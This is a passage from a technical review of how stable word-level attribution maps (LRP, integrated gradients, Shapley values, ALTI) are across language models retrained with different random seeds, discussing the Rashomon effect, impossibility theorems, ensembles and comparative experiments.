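The first factor is the correlation between the two models' exact Shapley values, and the second is the correlation between two runs on the same model. If the exact values correlated at 0.8, estimates with 2,000 samples would correlate at about 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.30, lower than the 0.39 for LRP. With 25 random orders, the correlation would be 0.67. A method with much more stable exact scores could therefore look less stable than LRP. These numbers are rough because Yang and colleagues report rank correlations and used other texts.

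More sampling reduces the noise but takes longer. At 184 seconds per text, explaining 1,000 texts under 100 models would take about 213 days on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly. This second model takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same scores for the same text. But it has to be trained on scores estimated the slow way, for around 5,000 texts in their experiments, and each model to be explained needs its own set of scores, which takes over ten days of computation per seed.

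Using the same random draws for every model would make the estimates repeatable, but not accurate. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₁·x₂, with x₁ for "good" and x₂ for "very", as in the first film-review example. In a review with both words, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "very", but an estimate from a single order in which "very" is added first gives 2 and 0. If every retrained model used that order, the maps would agree but contain the same error, and part of their apparent stability would come from the shared draws.

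Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated variation caused by retraining from variation caused by the explanation method by giving each run one seed for training the model and another for the explanation. They used Kernel SHAP on three tables of personal data, not on text. In the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, most of the variation came from retraining. In the large one, with 45,960 people, most of it came from the explanation method. Hwang and colleagues explain that a large training set produces similar models each time, while the method still represents absent features with a random sample of only 100 people.

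This noise differs somewhat from the noise in the restaurant reviews, because a new sample of people changes what "absent" means and so would change even exact Shapley values. Replacing absent words with a fixed token avoids that problem and leaves only the noise from sampling subsets. Hwang and colleagues also note that larger samples might reduce the variation. Their results show that training does not explain all the variation in sampled Shapley values, but they do not show that estimation noise would cause most of it for a fine-tuned language model.

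None of this applies to IG with a fixed baseline. Using too few steps makes a score inaccurate, but recomputing it gives the same result.

### Texts unlike any in training

LRP needs the model's activations and gradients only for the real text. IG also depends on how the model behaves on mixtures of embeddings, and Shapley values on how it behaves on texts with missing words. Training includes no such inputs, so there is little reason to expect models trained from different seeds to behave the same way on them.

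Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, develop this objection with a simple case. Someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's pre-training mask token. The mask token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, so the output for it depends largely on the pre-trained model, the settings and the seed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two retrained models both give "good" a score of 0.9, but give the mask token 0.3 and 0.7. The importance of "good" is then 0.6 under one model and 0.2 under the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not its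 random starting point.

The problem could be large for Shapley values because the formula gives every subset size the same total weight. In a 50-word text, half the weight falls on comparisons that start from 24 words or fewer, and many of those fragments would make no sense to a reader. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar worry about Shapley values, but the zero embedding they recommend as a baseline for IG is not a text either.

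To test how well models cope with missing words, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of filling the gaps. Mask tokens and a setting that makes the model ignore the missing positions reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model should produce the most natural texts, but it was often more than ten points worse than the best option. One possible reason is that a likely word can change the meaning, since "bad" fits most places where "good" does. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the model.

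These experiments show that missing words affect models and that the choice of replacement matters. They do not compare the ten seeds' maps with one another, so the claim that seeds disagree most on fragments remains an untested argument.

Hase and colleagues also propose a remedy: during training, they add a copy of each text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, so that fragments are no longer new to the model. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. They do not guarantee that it removes the influence of the seed. Like freezing the encoder, it also changes the model being explained, so it does not help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

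### Whether invariance is desirable

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should be implementation invariant. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) lists invariance among the principles a method should meet to be faithful. Bogaert and colleagues cite another survey, by Lyu and colleagues, for the opposite view, that an explanation of the reasoning process should be able to distinguish two different algorithms that reach the same answer. On that view, the scores of 4/3 and 2/3 for network B may not be a mistake, because network B uses x₁ twice, once to add and once to subtract, and an invariant method would not show this.

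Sundararajan and colleagues would answer that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, regardless of what happens in between. For word maps, their answer seems better. Someone who sees 4/3 and 2/3 cannot tell that the network adds x₁ twice and then subtracts it once, and is more likely to conclude, wrongly, that x₁ has twice as much effect as x₂. A description of the network's internal steps could usefully include the difference between A and B, but a single score per word cannot convey it.

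## The argument that the variation lies in the models

The opposing argument is that the variation comes from the models. Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different words. A faithful explanation must show the words its model relies on, so faithful explanations of these two models must differ. Replacing LRP with IG or Shapley values could make the explanations agree only by making at least one of them wrong.

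### Two words that always occur together

Suppose every positive film review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "moving", and every negative review contains neither. Let x₁ be 1 if "superb" is present and x₂ be 1 if "moving" is present. One training run produces the model f = x₁ and another produces g = x₂. Both classify every review in the dataset correctly.

For a positive review, LRP, IG and Shapley values all give (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. In f, LRP can pass relevance to only one input. The gradient of f is (1, 0) all along the IG path, and adding "moving" never changes the output, so the Shapley value of "moving" is zero. The same reasoning applies to g with the words swapped. Both maps are right, although their correlation is −1. Deleting "superb" would lower the output of f from 1 to 0 but leave the output of g at 1. The mean of the two maps, (0.5, 0.5), suggests that deleting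 either word would halve the output, which is true of neither model.

The two models disagree about any review that contains only one of the two words, but the dataset has no such reviews, so accuracy cannot reveal the difference.

Both models get the same map from the version of the Shapley value that defines a partial text's output as the average over all reviews containing its words. Any review with "moving" also has "superb", so under this definition "moving" alone raises the output of f to 1. If half of all reviews are positive, each word scores 0.25 under both models, so nobody could tell from the maps which word either model uses. If the correlation between the two words is only 0.9, "superb" scores 0.275 and "moving" 0.225 under f, and the reverse under g. This version is more stable because its scores partly describe which words go together in the data.

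### Many equally good models

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many almost equally good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) connects it with a newer idea, underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues described in 2022 and which concerns the failure of training to choose between such models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can lead to many solutions that perform equally well on held-out data, so that something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one it produces.

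Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two models can agree on every label and have almost entirely unrelated gradients. They start with a classifier that labels an input positive when its output is above zero, and any other bounded, continuous and piecewise smooth function u. They then build a second model by adding a constant to u where the label is positive and subtracting one where it is negative, with constants large enough to give u the matching sign. The second model gives the same labels as the classifier, but it has the gradients of u everywhere except close to the boundary between the labels, because adding a constant does not change a slope. IG is affected too if its path stays on one side of that boundary, because it averages the same gradients.

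The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, Black and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. The study measured importance by the gradient at a single point, which can change a lot when the function barely changes, so the models may have had more in common than the result suggests.

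### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the argument into a theorem about rankings of features. They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute Shapley value over a test set. They then define three properties that a ranking can have:

- It is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) is greater than φₖ(f).
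- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other. (IG's completeness, which concerns the sum of the scores, is a different property.)

The theorem needs one assumption, the Rashomon property, which says that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j above k for every model, including the one that gives k the higher score, so it is not faithful to that model.

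Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. In an appendix comparing it with Arrow's theorem on voting, they concede that a fixed ranking obviously can't match models that disagree, and that this is "just the definition of the Rashomon property".

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to explain when training produces models that disagree in this way. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles inside a trained model gives another model with the same expected error but with the two features' scores exchanged. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each should rank above the other half the time, which is why they compare the ranking of such a pair to a coin flip. The argument relies on the claim that exact ties have zero probability, which has only an informal proof.

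The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, dated 22 May 2026, with no journal or conference listed on its title page. Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem and most of the others with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. A logical error in the core theorem is therefore very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions hold for a particular kind of model.

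### Flip rates and their confound

Caraker and colleagues measure instability by the flip rate, roughly how often retrained models rank two features in opposite orders. Most of their experiments use tables of numbers and XGBoost, a program that builds a model from many small decision trees.

Their main example is a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 measurements, on which they trained 50 models. Two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate is only 2% because one is clearly more important than the other. A high flip rate therefore requires features to be similarly important as well as correlated. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%, but most of the ranking in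 those datasets could still be stable.

In the breast cancer experiment, each seed also changed how the data was split into training and test sets, a confound that Caraker and colleagues point out. With changing splits, 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) had flip rates above 10%. When they used the same split for every model, 102 pairs (23%) did. They attribute the difference to the changing test sets, but the training data had also changed, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. The lower figure is the better guide to the CamemBERT experiments, in which only the seed varied.

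Keeping the data fixed also weakens the coin-flip result. Even if two features are interchangeable in general, one will be slightly more useful in any particular sample, and every seed uses the same sample. This may be why single models flipped correlated pairs only 16% to 19% of the time in one simulation.

Neural networks trained on the breast cancer data were less stable than XGBoost, with 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) above the threshold. Caraker and colleagues explained the networks with Kernel SHAP, so part of this instability could have been estimation noise. To check, they explained a single network 20 times with different random background samples. Only 47 pairs (11%) were above the threshold, so most of the instability did not come from the sampling.

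Caraker and colleagues also compared Shapley values with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model gets. The share of unstable pairs was 41% with Shapley values and 91% with permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable with Shapley values, 175 were also unstable with permutation importance, and they conclude that correlation between features causes the instability, not the attribution method. But with 91% of all pairs unstable under permutation importance, about 164 of those 180 would be expected to overlap by chance. Switching from Shapley values to permutation importance also more than doubled the number of unstable pairs, so the choice of method strongly affected the amount of instability, even if no method could remove it.

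### From tables to text

The core theorem applies to words as well as to columns of a table, if retrained models rank some of the words in opposite orders. The symmetry argument applies less well to words, because two words are almost never interchangeable and every fine-tuning run starts from the same pre-trained model, which already represents them differently. Caraker and colleagues list training procedures with built-in preferences among features as an exception to their result, and fine-tuning a pre-trained model seems to be such a procedure.

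Their importance scores are also averages over a whole dataset, while a relevance map explains one text. They argue that rankings for single cases are at least as unstable on average, because averaging reduces the variation between seeds without changing the gap between two features. But averaging can change the gap. Suppose every review contains both "plot" and "acting". In half of the reviews "plot" scores 1 and "acting" scores 0, and in the other half the scores are reversed, with variations of about 0.01 between seeds. Each review's map then ranks the two words the same way under all seeds, but over the whole dataset both words average about 0.5, so their order depends on the seed.

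In the first of two small experiments on text, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on word frequencies in newsgroup posts. The most important word was unstable in 60% of the documents, although only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%. They attribute the small number of pairs to the weak correlations between words in such data. But if the correlations are weak, they can hardly be the main reason the top word changed so often. A simpler possibility is that several words in a document have similar scores, so a small change can reorder them.

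In the second experiment, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentences from film reviews with five different seeds. They scored each token by the average attention it received across all heads and layers. The flip rate was above 10% for 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, a single disagreeing model is enough to put a pair above that threshold. The rankings of whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.956 between models, far above the 0.15 and 0.39 for the LRP maps of two news passages.

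This does not make average attention a better explanation. It is the same for every label, and it probably changes little because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. When Caraker and colleagues instead added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of the pairs passed the threshold, but the noise was about 20 times as large as the changes made by fine-tuning. They present the attention results as preliminary evidence, not an extension of the theorem.

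### Disagreement between scores and disagreement between models

The theorem defines faithfulness by the scores φ, which come from an attribution method, so it also holds when the method causes the disagreement. For example, LRP with the positive-only rule gave network B from the previous section the scores (4/3, 2/3), and would give (2/3, 4/3) to its mirror image, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(x₂). Yet both networks compute x₁ + x₂ when the inputs are not negative. These scores have the Rashomon property, so no ranking can be faithful to them, stable and complete at once. IG and Shapley values give both networks the same scores, which removes the conflict.

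Opposite rankings therefore don't prove that two models rely on different words. Caraker and colleagues show that the instability is unavoidable once the scores conflict, but the argument that the variation lies in the models holds only if the scores are also correct.

IG and Shapley values do not guarantee this either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers every method whose scores add up to the output and combine linearly across models, for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. It concerns explanations of a single model, not retraining, but a difference in IG maps between seeds does not alone establish what the models do differently.

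Even if the scores are right, it follows only that some variation can be unavoidable. When a text has one usable clue, equally accurate models can differ very little, as the nearly identical maps for "John" and "James" showed. News articles contain many clues, so real differences between the CamemBERT models are plausible, but their size is unknown.

For the first news passage, the LRP maps of two models had a correlation of 0.15. By the calculation in the previous section, a perfectly faithful method with the same signal would also give a correlation of 0.15 if all the variation between seeds reflected real differences between the models, but 0.64 if only a tenth of it did.

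### Explaining the set of models

One reply is to accept that the models differ and explain what they have in common. Caraker and colleagues propose Dash (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains M models with different seeds and averages their importance scores. The variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/M. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across seeds. Ranking the two features correctly 95% of the time takes about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models, which is three models if σ equals Δ and 68 if σ is five times Δ.

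In the simulation where single models had flip rates of 16% to 19%, averaging over 25 models reduced the rates to between 3% and 4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because it reduces only estimation noise.

The two measurements of tumour size were harder to rank. Their flip rate was 45% with either one or ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so any average over 50 different models uses all of them and always gives the same result. For this pair Δ/σ is about 0.15, which by their formula requires about 120 models. An average over 50 new models would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

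Averaging does not require Shapley values. The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), describes software that accepts scores from any attribution method, so one could also average LRP maps. In the simple model of scores, with signal S and noise N, the averages from two separate groups of M models have a correlation of

S / (S + N/M).

For the first news passage, this rises from 0.15 for single models to 0.82 with 25 models per group and 0.95 with 100. Averaging could therefore make LRP explanations very stable without a more complex method. Fine-tuning 25 CamemBERT models takes three to four hours. Their average would still depend on a single pre-training run.

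However, the average of 25 maps would have a correlation of only 0.35 with the map of another separately trained model. The average would describe the training procedure reliably but the model in use poorly.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Dash leaves the deployed model as it is and explains the population of models that training could have produced. If m features are interchangeable, it should report a tie and discard the order that a single model gives them. This loses log₂(m!) bits of information, or 1 bit for two features and 6.9 for five. Caraker and colleagues argue that these bits are unreliable because they would change with retraining. But in the example with "superb" and "moving", the lost bit identifies which word f uses, and someone looking for a fault in f needs to know that. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the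 single model's scores, with a warning that the latter are unstable.

Bensmail's method sorts the maps of retrained models into clusters to find groups that an average would hide. If half the models were like f and half like g, it would find two clusters of equal size, while the average would be just (0.5, 0.5). On the breast cancer data and a dataset on criminal reoffending, Bensmail often found several clusters among equally accurate models.

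The clusters may still differ very little. Before sorting the maps, Bensmail subtracts the mean map from each one and rescales the result to a standard length, which puts the maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) as far apart as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Using the ensemble itself

The average map would be faithful if the deployed system were also an average. If someone combined f and g into a single classifier with the output (x₁ + x₂)/2, deleting either word from a positive review would halve the output, and (0.5, 0.5) would be the correct map.

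IG and Shapley values with a fixed baseline are linear, so for any set of models, the map of the averaged output is exactly the average of the individual maps. This is not guaranteed for Chefer and colleagues' version of LRP, because it drops negative values and multiplies layers together, or for Dash scores, because Dash averages absolute values. The guarantee is an advantage of IG and Shapley values for someone willing to deploy an ensemble, but it comes from their linearity, not their greater complexity.

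Black and colleagues also change the deployed system, but their selective ensembles combine votes instead of outputs. They train n models with different seeds, count the votes for each label and test whether the most popular label's lead over the second is statistically significant. If it isn't, the ensemble gives no label. With ten models and a significance threshold of 0.05, a vote of nine to one is significant (p = 0.02), but eight to two is not (p = 0.11). They prove that the probability of the ensemble returning a different label from the one most retrained models would give is no higher than the threshold.

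On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never contradicted one another when they gave a label, and in most cases they abstained on only 1% to 5% of the test data. Ordinary ensembles, which always give a label, also made explanations more stable, on average doubling the agreement between attributions on the main measures. Abstaining increased this agreement further when the individual models varied a lot.

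Black and colleagues' method achieves this stability, but it needs extra computation and leaves some cases unanswered. An ensemble of ten CamemBERT models would need ten times the computation for every article. It also would not help someone who wants an explanation of a decision that a single model has already made.

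## Experiments that compared methods across retrained models

The most direct test would be to retrain a language model many times and explain the same texts with LRP, IG and Shapley values. The closest experiments cover only part of this. One compares LRP with gradients, another compares IG with Shapley values, and others use images or a looser measure of agreement. Most date from 2019 to 2022, and their models are small by current standards.

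### Relevance propagation against gradients

In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) compared LRP with the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and attention tracing, which passes relevance down to the words using only the attention weights. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentiment in four datasets, trained it again from a different initialisation, and computed the correlation between the scores each method gave for the two models.

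| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient times input | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Long film reviews | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

LRP was never more stable than the two simplest methods in the table, the plain gradient and gradient times input. It was less stable than gradient times input on every dataset, by 0.01 to 0.07.

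These differences may not be reliable, because each dataset had only one pair of models and another pair of seeds could change the order. Bogaert and colleagues also note that Wu and Ong did not check whether the two models were equally accurate and did not limit the comparison to texts that both models labelled the same way.

All the LRP correlations are 0.79 or higher, far above the 0.15 and 0.39 for the two French news passages. The texts may explain part of the difference, since sentiment often depends on a few strong words. Wu and Ong also used a different version of LRP from Bogaert and colleagues, and they ignored the sign of the scores. If one model gives three words the scores 2, −2 and 0 and another gives them −2, 2 and 0, the correlation is −1. Without the signs, both maps become 2, 2 and 0, and the correlation is 1. A high value in the table therefore means that both models' maps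 gave weight to the same words, but not necessarily in the same direction.

If the correlation pools words from many texts, differences between texts would raise it further. LRP divides the model's output among the words, so an output of 1 gives an average score of 0.2 per word in a five-word text and 0.02 in a 50-word text. Two models' scores could disagree on every word within both texts and still correlate positively over all 55 words.

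### Integrated gradients against Shapley values

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared IG and Shapley values on the same retrained language models. They built classifiers on four pre-trained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each). The four datasets contained financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies labelled with the person's profession. They trained each of the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset twice, changing only the random starting weights of the layers above the encoder.

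They explained the predictions with four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), IG and Kernel SHAP. For each text, they took the top quarter of tokens in each of the two models' maps and measured the overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random maps would overlap by about 14%. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

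| Encoder | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69% | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| RoBERTa | 56% | 61% | 40% | 60% |
| DistilBERT | 77% | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 69% | 70% | 59% | 63% |
| All four | 68% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

Two maps with an overlap of 68% share roughly 81% of their top tokens, and two with an overlap of 56% share about 72%. IG had the lowest overlap of the four methods in 11 of the 16 combinations and beat the plain gradient in only one. Kernel SHAP beat IG in 12 combinations, but it beat the plain gradient only with RoBERTa, where it did so on all four datasets.

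The encoder mattered as much as the method. The least stable method with DistilBERT (70%) had a higher overlap than the most stable method with RoBERTa (61%). For whole film reviews, the overlap for IG was 82% with DistilBERT and 36% with RoBERTa. Testing only one of these encoders could have led to a very different conclusion about IG.

Zafar and colleagues compared maps only for texts to which both models gave the same label. They report that the models agreed on the vast majority of texts, but did not test whether the models' accuracies differed significantly. Each combination also has only two models, although results from 16 combinations are less likely to be misleading than results from one.

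The result for IG contradicts the expectation that averaging gradients along a path makes maps more stable. This may be because Zafar and colleagues turned the scores for each embedding into a single token score by treating them as a vector and taking its length, rather than adding them up. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 1), the baseline is zero, and the average gradients along the path are (2, 0) for one model and (1, 1) for another. IG then gives the two parts of the embedding the scores (2, 0) for the first model and (1, 1) for the second. Both pairs add up to 2, so the word contributes equally to both models' outputs, but the lengths are 2 and 1.41, so the maps differ. The experiment may therefore understate the stability of ordinary IG scores, which add the parts. Zafar and colleagues used the length because an alternative that multiplies the gradient by the input mostly made the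 gradient methods' maps much less faithful.

Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it gives each token one score directly, but its 65% would be higher without estimation noise. Exact Shapley values might therefore be more stable than the plain gradient, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

The plain gradient was the most stable method, but Kernel SHAP was almost as stable and much better at finding words the model needed. To test faithfulness, Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from the top of each map until the label changed. Averaged over the 16 combinations, this took 48% of the tokens for the plain gradient, 47% for SmoothGrad, 44% for IG and 27% for Kernel SHAP, compared with 62% for a random order. The test somewhat favours Kernel SHAP, which also computes its scores by removing words. The plain gradient's stability may have little to do with what the models learned, since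 its maps overlapped just as much when one of the two models had an untrained head.

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, compared scores for whole sentences with scores for tokens, again using IG and SHAP on models with different initialisations. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the overlap between the two models was higher for sentences. Part of this increase would occur by chance. In a review with four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, and two random maps pick the same one a quarter of the time, so the expected overlap is 25%. For a review of 200 tokens, the expected overlap is about 14%.

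### Shapley values and integrated gradients on images

In *Agree to Disagree*, a study of image classifiers, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed of Durham University also found SHAP more stable than IG. They trained several kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits, and fine-tuned the DenseNet-121 network to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They varied the seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate.

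To compare two training runs, they collected the maps of the same images from both models and trained a logistic regression to tell which model each map came from. If M is its accuracy, the consistency of the two models is

C = 1 − 2 · |M − 0.5|

The consistency score C ranges from 1, when the logistic regression can only guess which model produced a map (M = 0.5), to 0, when it always identifies the right model (M = 1). For the chest X-rays, with only the seed changed, average consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.20 with IG, so the logistic regression identified the source of about 83% of the SHAP maps and 90% of the IG maps. For one of the digit networks, consistency was 0.06 with SHAP and 0 with IG.

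This measure is very different from a correlation, so these numbers can't be compared directly with those for text, which look far better. Suppose two models have identical maps, except that the second always gives one corner pixel 0.01 more. The logistic regression can learn to use that pixel to tell the models apart, so the consistency is 0, although the correlation between the maps is almost 1. The consistency can also be 1 when two models disagree about every image. Suppose the maps have two pixels, and the first model gives (1, 0) for half of the images and (0, 1) for the other half, while the second model does the reverse for every image. Both models produce the same collection of maps, so the logistic regression can only guess. Low consistency shows that a systematic difference exists, but not how large it is or whether a person would notice it.

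Watson and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the models, not the explanation methods, because several tests of the maps' quality were only weakly related to consistency. But explanations of the same chest X-ray models were more consistent with SHAP than with IG, so the method must account for part of the inconsistency. They suggest that IG is less consistent because it uses the network's weights. That explanation is incomplete, because IG uses the weights only to compute gradients, which depend on the function the network computes and not on how its weights implement it.

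They also compared the inner layers of networks trained on digits with different seeds. The final layers were very similar, but the middle layers differed a great deal, as one would expect if retraining changed the wiring more than the function. Different wiring cannot fully explain the differences between the SHAP maps, however, because Shapley values don't depend on wiring. Those differences must come from how the networks respond to images with missing parts, estimation noise, or both.

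### LIME and the position of the top word

In the most recent comparison on text, *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, with ten seeds each. They applied six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, IG, and each of the two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

Three of the datasets consisted of random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, so the models could not learn anything useful from them and performed at about chance level. The fourth task was to decide whether a text described causes and effects. Each text combined three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset contained all six possible orders of them, so that no position was more informative than another. Both models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) above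 0.98 out of 1 on this task.

For each model and method, Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in every test text. They then compared the distributions of these positions between seeds, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For the random sequences, LIME and IG gave the most consistent results. For the causal texts, the distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. LIME was again the most consistent, but IG was no longer among the most consistent methods. With BERT, IG had a distance of 0.13 and IG multiplied by the input had 0.15, the highest in this part of the study.

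The comparison does not show whether the models' explanations match for a particular text. Suppose there are only two test texts, A and B. One model's top word is in the first sentence of A and the last sentence of B, and for the other model these positions are reversed. Both models have one top word in a first sentence and one in a last sentence, so the distance is 0, even though their top words are in different sentences in each text.

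This may also explain why LIME, which relies on random sampling, did so well. Sampling can change which word LIME ranks highest in a single text, but over hundreds of texts these changes largely cancel out. LIME might look considerably worse in a text-by-text comparison of its maps.

As in the task where the name "John" was missing, the texts without causal language had no deciding word to highlight, and their top words were more often function words and punctuation marks.

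### Methods that follow attention

Attention-based methods vary widely in stability. Wu and Ong found that attention tracing was the least stable method on all four datasets. It was also close to useless for finding important words, since deleting the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as deleting random ones. But Caraker and colleagues found that average attention hardly changed between their five DistilBERT models.

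A more elaborate member of the family did better. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, developed ALTI, which also takes into account the vectors that attention combines. Within a layer, each token's new vector is a sum of contributions from all the tokens. ALTI measures how close each contribution is to the sum by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates:

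1. Suppose two tokens contribute (2, 1) and (1, 0). The new vector is (3, 1), whose coordinates add up to 4.
2. The first contribution differs from the new vector by 1 + 0 = 1, and the second differs by 2 + 1 = 3.
3. ALTI subtracts each difference from 4, which leaves 3 and 1, and replaces any negative result with zero.
4. It divides by the total, so the two tokens get shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

In each layer, the shares for all pairs of tokens form a table. ALTI multiplies these tables together and takes the row for the classification token, much as Chefer and colleagues do with their tables.

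Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of BERT to classify sentences from film reviews. The versions had different random weights before pre-training, not just in the classification head, so the experiment covers the part of training randomness that the CamemBERT studies leave out. For every pair of models, they calculated the overlap between the top-scoring quarters of the two maps and the rank correlation between all the scores. ALTI's maps agreed more than those of the gradient methods, including IG, by both measures.

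On the same task, ALTI also performed better on a test of faithfulness. Removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.22 for IG. This is the best evidence in these studies that a more complex method can be more stable without being less faithful. However, the test comes from ALTI's own developers, and they don't describe checking whether the ten models were equally accurate or gave the texts the same labels.

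ALTI may also be stable because it ignores the classification head. As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, this means it cannot explain why a model chose one label over another. Two models with the same encoder would get identical ALTI maps even if their heads gave opposite labels. This would be the case for the CamemBERT models with frozen encoders, which differ only in their heads. The encoders did differ in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, so their result is not trivial, but ALTI still leaves out variation in the head, which affects gradients.

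### Changing the training instead of the method

The earliest of these studies, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019), found that no explanation method was clearly best and tried to stabilise the models instead. Madhyastha and Jain trained convolutional networks and LSTMs, both common before transformers, on film reviews, news, tweets, medical records and pairs of sentences. They used ten seeds each and repeated part of the attention analysis with 100.

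Madhyastha and Jain used attention weights, gradients and LIME to explain the predictions of models trained with different random seeds. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words changed from one seed to another. The three methods followed similar patterns, and the paper does not rank them. The comparison was not limited to texts that all the models labelled alike, so different labels may explain some of the disagreement.

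Madhyastha and Jain's remedy is to average the model's weights during training. Normally, the model keeps the weights from the end of training or from the best-performing epoch (one pass through the training data). Madhyastha and Jain instead keep a running average of the weights after every small batch of texts and replace the current weights with this average at the end of each epoch. If a weight took the values 1, 3 and 5 in an epoch of three batches, the next epoch would start from 3 instead of 5. A second version updates the average only after unusually large changes to the weights. Both versions average weights within one training run, so they produce a single model rather than an ensemble.

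Weight averaging reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average. It usually had little effect on accuracy itself, though the average accuracy of convolutional networks on diabetes patients' records fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. It also made explanations more similar across seeds with all three methods. In one comparison, the difference between the seeds' attention weights fell by about 60%.

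LIME uses only a model's outputs, so internal differences that don't affect those outputs cannot change its maps. Since weight averaging made LIME's maps more consistent, it must have made the models respond more similarly to varied versions of the texts. Part of the earlier disagreement therefore came from real differences between the models, which supports the argument that no choice of method could remove all of the variation. But Madhyastha and Jain did not test transformers, and weight averaging may help less when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned for only one or two epochs.

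Watson and colleagues tried ensembles, with mixed results. For digits, an ensemble of ten networks had a consistency of 0.22, compared with 0 for similar single networks. For chest X-rays, an ensemble of three networks had 0.34, barely above the 0.33 for single networks. The measure may miss a real improvement for X-rays. Under the simple model of signal and noise, averaging the maps of three models would raise a correlation from 0.15 to 0.35, but a logistic regression could still recognise each ensemble from small, systematic differences.

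### Changing the settings as well as the seed

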